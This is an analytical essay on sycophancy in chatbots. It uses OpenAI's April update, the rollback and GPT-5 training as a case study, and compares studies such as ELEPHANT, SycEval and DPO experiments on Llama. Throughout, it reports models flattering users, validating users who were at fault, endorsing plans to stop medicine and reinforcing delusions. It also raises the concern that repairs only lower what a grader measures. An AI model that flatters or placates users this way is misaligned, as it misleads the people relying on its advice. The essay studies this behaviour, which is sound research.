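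The three groups of ratings also related differently to approval. People said they would be more willing to use chatbots that seemed excited and less willing to use those that seemed obsequious, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. They were judging other people's conversations, and might have enjoyed flattery more if it had been directed at them. Still, if thumbs ratings followed the same pattern, they would reward an enthusiastic tone much more consistently than open flattery.

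Praise and validation seem to occur together in models' replies. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared replies that human judges considered excessively flattering with replies they did not. An existing measure of social sycophancy, which includes validation, scored the flattering reply higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But if both behaviours are more common in moral discussions than in chemistry problems, the subject could produce much of that overlap.

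The same researchers found that models adjust their praise little to what the user has done. They estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, based on its quality and the user's expected ability. For GPT-5.4, this estimate was roughly 200 times higher in the most deserving tenth of cases than in the least deserving tenth, but the praise the model gave was only about four times higher. This looks more like a habit of praising than a careful attempt to please each person. But adding "What do you think?" to a message raised the share of GPT-5.4's replies with excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%. An approval-seeking model would probably respond to such a cue, but so would one that had learned to give compliments when asked for an opinion.

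### Different studies, different behaviours

Researchers often reach conflicting conclusions about sycophancy because they measure different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours they covered by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with factual errors, while 12 covered open praise, 11 covered open validation of emotions, and one covered subtler deference to the user's abilities.

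Experts don't agree on the boundaries of sycophancy either. Of the 106 the researchers surveyed, 94.3% considered it a significant problem. But when they rated how sycophantic 24 behaviours were, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of the whole group's average was 0.96, so the collective view was stable even though few experts held it individually. They generally recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but were close to neutral on whether deference conveyed through language or tone was.

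Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with two benchmarks that appear to rank the same models in opposite orders, although the benchmarks tested different Gemini models and the gap on one was small. On *SycEval*, which tests whether models change their answers under pressure, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest sycophancy rate of three models, at 62.5%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 56.7%. On ELEPHANT, which tests social sycophancy, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, as EMARKETER reported, and GPT-4o scored highest.

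*SycEval* also counted a change of answer as sycophantic even when the new answer was correct, and such changes made up about three-quarters of the sycophancy it reported. A model that often corrects its mistakes when challenged could therefore look very sycophantic on *SycEval* without validating anyone's feelings. Because much of what *SycEval* measured may not have been sycophancy, GPT-4o's opposite positions on the two tests don't show that its agreement and validation have separate mechanisms.

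The two most informative steering experiments differ in a similar way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separates praise from agreement with a claim, while Sun and colleagues connect validation to the model giving in when a user objects. Both findings could hold for HH. Its praise might have had a separate mechanism, while its validation of doubts and its endorsement of rash decisions might have shared one.

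OpenAI could investigate this if it has kept HH and GG. It could run both models on conversations in which HH's only fault was excessive praise, subtract GG's average activations from HH's, and add the difference to GG's activations. If GG then also began to encourage furious messages and endorse plans to stop taking medicine, the April update probably strengthened a mechanism these behaviours share. If GG only praised people more, the behaviours probably have separate mechanisms. If GG also became effusive in tasks with nobody to please, a change of character would again be the more likely explanation.

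## What did the repairs remove, and what did they leave?

If a single disposition to please caused everything HH did, a repair that weakened it should have reduced every form of sycophancy. OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt, then restored the earlier model, and later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It published measurements only for GPT-5.

### The emergency prompt

In the old system prompt, OpenAI told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on. The next line in the leaked copy that Willison published was "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI replaced that passage with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." OpenAI also told ChatGPT to be professional.

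The rewrite removed an instruction to adapt to the user and added one against flattery, so any improvement could have come from either change. Willison at first suspected the line about the user's vibe. He later added that OpenAI had ruled it out as the cause, and that other people had seen the line in the prompt long before the update.

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the new prompt had relieved much of the problem, but gave no before-and-after rates. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is more guarded about such fixes, saying that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

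Even a large improvement would have revealed little about the model's motives, because one instruction can suppress several unrelated habits. For example, an instruction to answer in French would change greetings, recipes and legal advice together, but that wouldn't show that the model had a single motive for writing them in English.

Instructions don't always reduce every form of approval-seeking, either. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) told the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to be less validating, less indirect and so on "when it is appropriate to do so". On general requests for advice, indirect answers had been 78 percentage points more common than in human replies, and became 14 points less common. Validation rose from 56 points above the human rate to 71. Without the clause about appropriateness, the instructions removed affirmation even where it was suitable.

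### The rollback as an experiment

OpenAI reversed every April change to the model at once. According to the system card, it also changed the prompt of the version it kept in service. Someone who noticed less flattery in May was therefore using a different model with different instructions.

Between late March and early May, ChatGPT's users probably encountered all four combinations of model and prompt.

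| Model | Old prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GG | 27 March to the April update | After the rollback |
| HH | 25 to 27 April | 28 April, until the rollback reached each user |

If OpenAI kept enough conversations from each period, it could compare the two models under the same prompt and the two prompts on the same model. These comparisons would be rough. McLaughlin's remark about the launch suggests that some of HH's original prompt may have been new, in which case GG never ran with exactly the same wording. By 28 April, many users had also started trying to provoke flattery. Even a perfect comparison would show only the combined effect of all the training changes.

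### Training GPT-5 against sycophancy

When training GPT-5, OpenAI added a reward signal that discouraged flattery. The signal was a sycophancy score given to the model's responses in conversations resembling those in ChatGPT.

OpenAI then measured the results in two ways. The first was an offline test on a fixed set of messages that might elicit a bad response, where a lower score is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main (the faster version of GPT-5) scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking (which reasons before it answers) scored 0.040. The second was a set of early A/B tests on real traffic. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% lower with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% lower among paying users.

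These are large reductions, and the second measurement is especially valuable because it comes from ordinary use. But OpenAI gave one overall figure for each test and didn't list the behaviours its grader counted. Suppose 0.145 meant 14.5% of replies, with 10% containing excessive praise and another 4.5% accepting a bad assumption. Training that cut excessive praise to 0.7% and didn't reduce the second fault would lower the total to 5.2%, the same improvement OpenAI reported.

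### Did the forms fall together?

*ELEPHANT* uses a language model to give separate scores for emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. Cheng and colleagues treat all three as ways of protecting the user's self-image.

The questions come from four collections. The first contains general requests for advice. The second contains posts from people who asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and were told by readers that they had. The third contains statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The fourth contains pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. For these pairs, the researchers also asked the model for only a verdict and counted how often it told both people that they were in the right.

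The table gives GPT-4o's score first and GPT-5's second. The first two columns show percentage points above the rate in human replies, and the third shows percentage points above 50%. The last column shows the percentage of pairs in which the model did the same thing for both sides.

| Form | General advice | User at fault | Doubtful assumptions | Both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 56 → 44 | 76 → 45 | | 69 → 47 |
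| Indirect advice | 78 → 32 | 87 → 25 | | 60 → 14 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 34 → 22 | 34 → 41 | 34 → 45 | 74 → 81 |
| Siding with the user | | | | 40 → 22 |

Indirect advice became much less common and validation fell by a smaller amount, but acceptance of the user's framing rose in three of the four collections.

Different forms of approval-seeking could fall by unequal amounts and still have a common source. If weakening a shared tendency divided the odds of every form by four, a form that had appeared in 95% of replies would still appear in 83%, while one that had appeared in 50% would drop to 20%. Comparing odds instead of percentages helps to allow for this. On the paired conflicts, the odds of siding with both people fell to 0.42 times their earlier level and the odds of validating both fell to 0.40 times, which are close enough to suggest a common cause. The odds of giving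 both people indirect advice fell much further, to 0.11 times their earlier level. The odds of accepting both people's framing rose by half, which a weaker shared tendency could not explain on its own.

GPT-5 might have replaced obvious flattery with a subtler way of pleasing people, as Adler had warned it could. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, raises the same concern but calls subtler sycophancy a short-term improvement. Accepting a user's framing is an unlikely substitute for flattery, however, because raters don't seem to reward it. In public preference data, Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers were more validating and more indirect than rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's framing.

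The comparison doesn't directly measure the repair of HH, because the researchers tested GPT-4o's November 2024 version, which predates the controversial updates. OpenAI, by contrast, compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o. The researchers also tested GPT-5 through the API, where "GPT-5" was the thinking version, so some of the difference may come from the model's reasoning before it answered.

In a separate study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, human graders scored 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much negative behaviour as GPT-4o. Praise fell less, from an average intensity of 1.66 per turn to 0.78, according to figures quoted in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). The other negative behaviours, which included reinforcing delusions and escalating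 the user's emotions, must therefore have fallen further. Yet GPT-5 steered users towards safer ground only slightly more often than GPT-4o.

### Training against one form at a time

OpenAI did not disclose what GPT-5's training targeted, so the model is a poor test of suppression. Cheng and colleagues ran a better test on Llama-3-8B. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. To reduce validation, for example, they preferred the less validating of two answers when human replies had not validated the user, and the more validating answer when human replies had. They trained other copies to reduce indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing.

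The table shows results on posts whose authors were at fault, again in points above the human rate. The researchers scored the trained copies on a held-out portion of the posts.

| Trained against | Validation | Indirect advice | Accepting framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 75 | 35 |
| Validation | −3 | 32 | 23 |
| Indirect advice | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Accepting framing | 40 | 54 | 41 |

Training against validation more than halved the excess of indirect advice, and training against indirect advice did the same to validation. Both also reduced acceptance of the user's framing, though by only 3 and 12 points on general advice. This is some of the best evidence that these behaviors share a source.

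The bottom row complicates this, because training against framing did not reduce framing on these posts but lowered validation by 18 points and indirect advice by 21. The training may have altered something more general, such as how blunt the model was. The pairs could also have taught several things at once, because an answer without sympathy is often more direct too. To rule this out, the researchers would need pairs that differ only in validation. The copy trained against indirect advice also sided with both people more often, in 75% of conflicts, up from 68%.

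Cheng and colleagues also rewrote users' messages in the third person, so that GPT-4o was judging somebody else's behaviour. On posts whose writers were at fault, validation fell from 76 to 32 points above the human rate and indirect advice from 87 to 43, while acceptance of the framing rose from 34 to 41. Validation and indirect advice evidently depend on whether the user is the person being judged, as they would if the model were seeking approval. But they could also have fallen because the model had nobody in the conversation to comfort.

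### Sycophancy in 2026

Results on the same benchmark are less encouraging for a later OpenAI model. In April and May 2026, Klem and Peters ran *ELEPHANT*'s Reddit posts on ChatGPT-5.3 and three competitors, through both the API and the consumer apps. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default on 5 May, partway through the study. These are raw percentages, without the human rate subtracted.

| Form, ChatGPT-5.3 | API | ChatGPT app |
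|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 96 | 96 |
| Indirect advice | 75 | 92 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 63 | 93 |
| Siding with both people | 20 | 45 |

Only the last row is on the same scale as the earlier results. Through the API, ChatGPT-5.3 sided with both people about as often as GPT-5 (22%). In the app, it did so slightly more often than the old GPT-4o did through the API (40%).

The other rows allow a rougher comparison. GPT-4o gave indirect advice 87 points more often than humans did, and no rate can exceed 100%, so the human rate was at most 13%. GPT-5's rate was 25 points above the human rate, so it was at most 38%. ChatGPT-5.3's rate of 75% through the API is about twice that maximum. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 validated at most 69% of these users, compared with 96% for ChatGPT-5.3. Acceptance of the user's framing can hardly have risen, because GPT-5's rate was already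 at least 62%.

Validation and indirect advice, the two forms that changed together in the Llama experiment, seem to have returned together, while the others did not change. Part of the difference may come from comparing GPT-5's thinking version with a faster chat model. The judge was also too strict. Among replies where two human annotators agreed on whether the reply accepted the user's framing, they marked 30% as accepting it, while the judge marked 52%. The absolute rates are therefore doubtful, but both studies used GPT-4o as the judge with the same instructions.

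The gap between API and app matters for any claim that a company has repaired its chatbot. Klem and Peters started a fresh conversation for every question, so earlier messages can't explain the gap. Hidden instructions or other app features might, but they couldn't identify which. Apps don't always make things worse. DeepSeek's model sided with both people in 82% of conflicts through the API and 43% in its app.

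Memory can increase sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that profiles drawn from a user's history were associated with the largest increases in agreement. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately. Emotional cues also affect how models respond. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) compared seven models' judgements of the same material when it came from a third party and when it came from the user. The models softened or withheld criticism of the user, most of all when the user was lonely or distressed, and often gave non-committal answers instead of agreeing.

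#### Is sycophancy growing?

In November 2026, news reports of a Stanford study suggested that sycophancy was growing while other weaknesses faded. Губайловский wrote on the Russian site TechInsider, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), that a tendency to agree with users was one of three faults that had grown stronger.

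Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. Models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, though individual models may still do so. Their tendency to match their praise to the user's preference had strengthened.

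One form of sycophancy therefore faded across eight developers' models while another grew, which is hard to explain if training only strengthens or weakens a single tendency. Better knowledge may explain part of the difference, since a model that is surer of a fact is harder to talk out of it, but knowledge can't settle a judgment such as how good a poem is.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's position than against it. The overall upward trend since 2024 was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136).

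Sycophancy rates also depend heavily on the subject and on how sycophancy is defined. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic's classifier checked for traits such as proportionate praise and a willingness to push back. By *ELEPHANT*'s broader standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 validated about 93% of the users in its app whom Reddit had judged to be at fault.

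### Did OpenAI repair only what it measured?

When repairs reduce some behaviours more than others, the difference may be due more to the repairs than to the models. If a developer rewards a model for low scores from a grader, the behaviours that the grader counts should become less common. The others may stay as common as before, even if all of them once had the same cause.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency was particularly hard to measure and that it was still developing its evaluations. By October, it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its next repair and built new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this work made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65 to 80% less common.

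Ye and colleagues' review found far more papers on factual agreement than on praise or validation. They warn that a remedy for agreement may not work on praise. The Stanford results fit that warning, since the fault that faded was factual agreement, which researchers have tested most.

But GPT-5's biggest improvement was a fall in indirect advice, which the target can't easily explain because vagueness was not among the faults OpenAI had listed in HH. Either the grader penalised vagueness anyway, or training against other forms reduced it, as happened in Llama. The second explanation would support the idea that at least validation and indirect advice share a source. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing the grader's instructions and GPT-5's scores on the forms those instructions left out.
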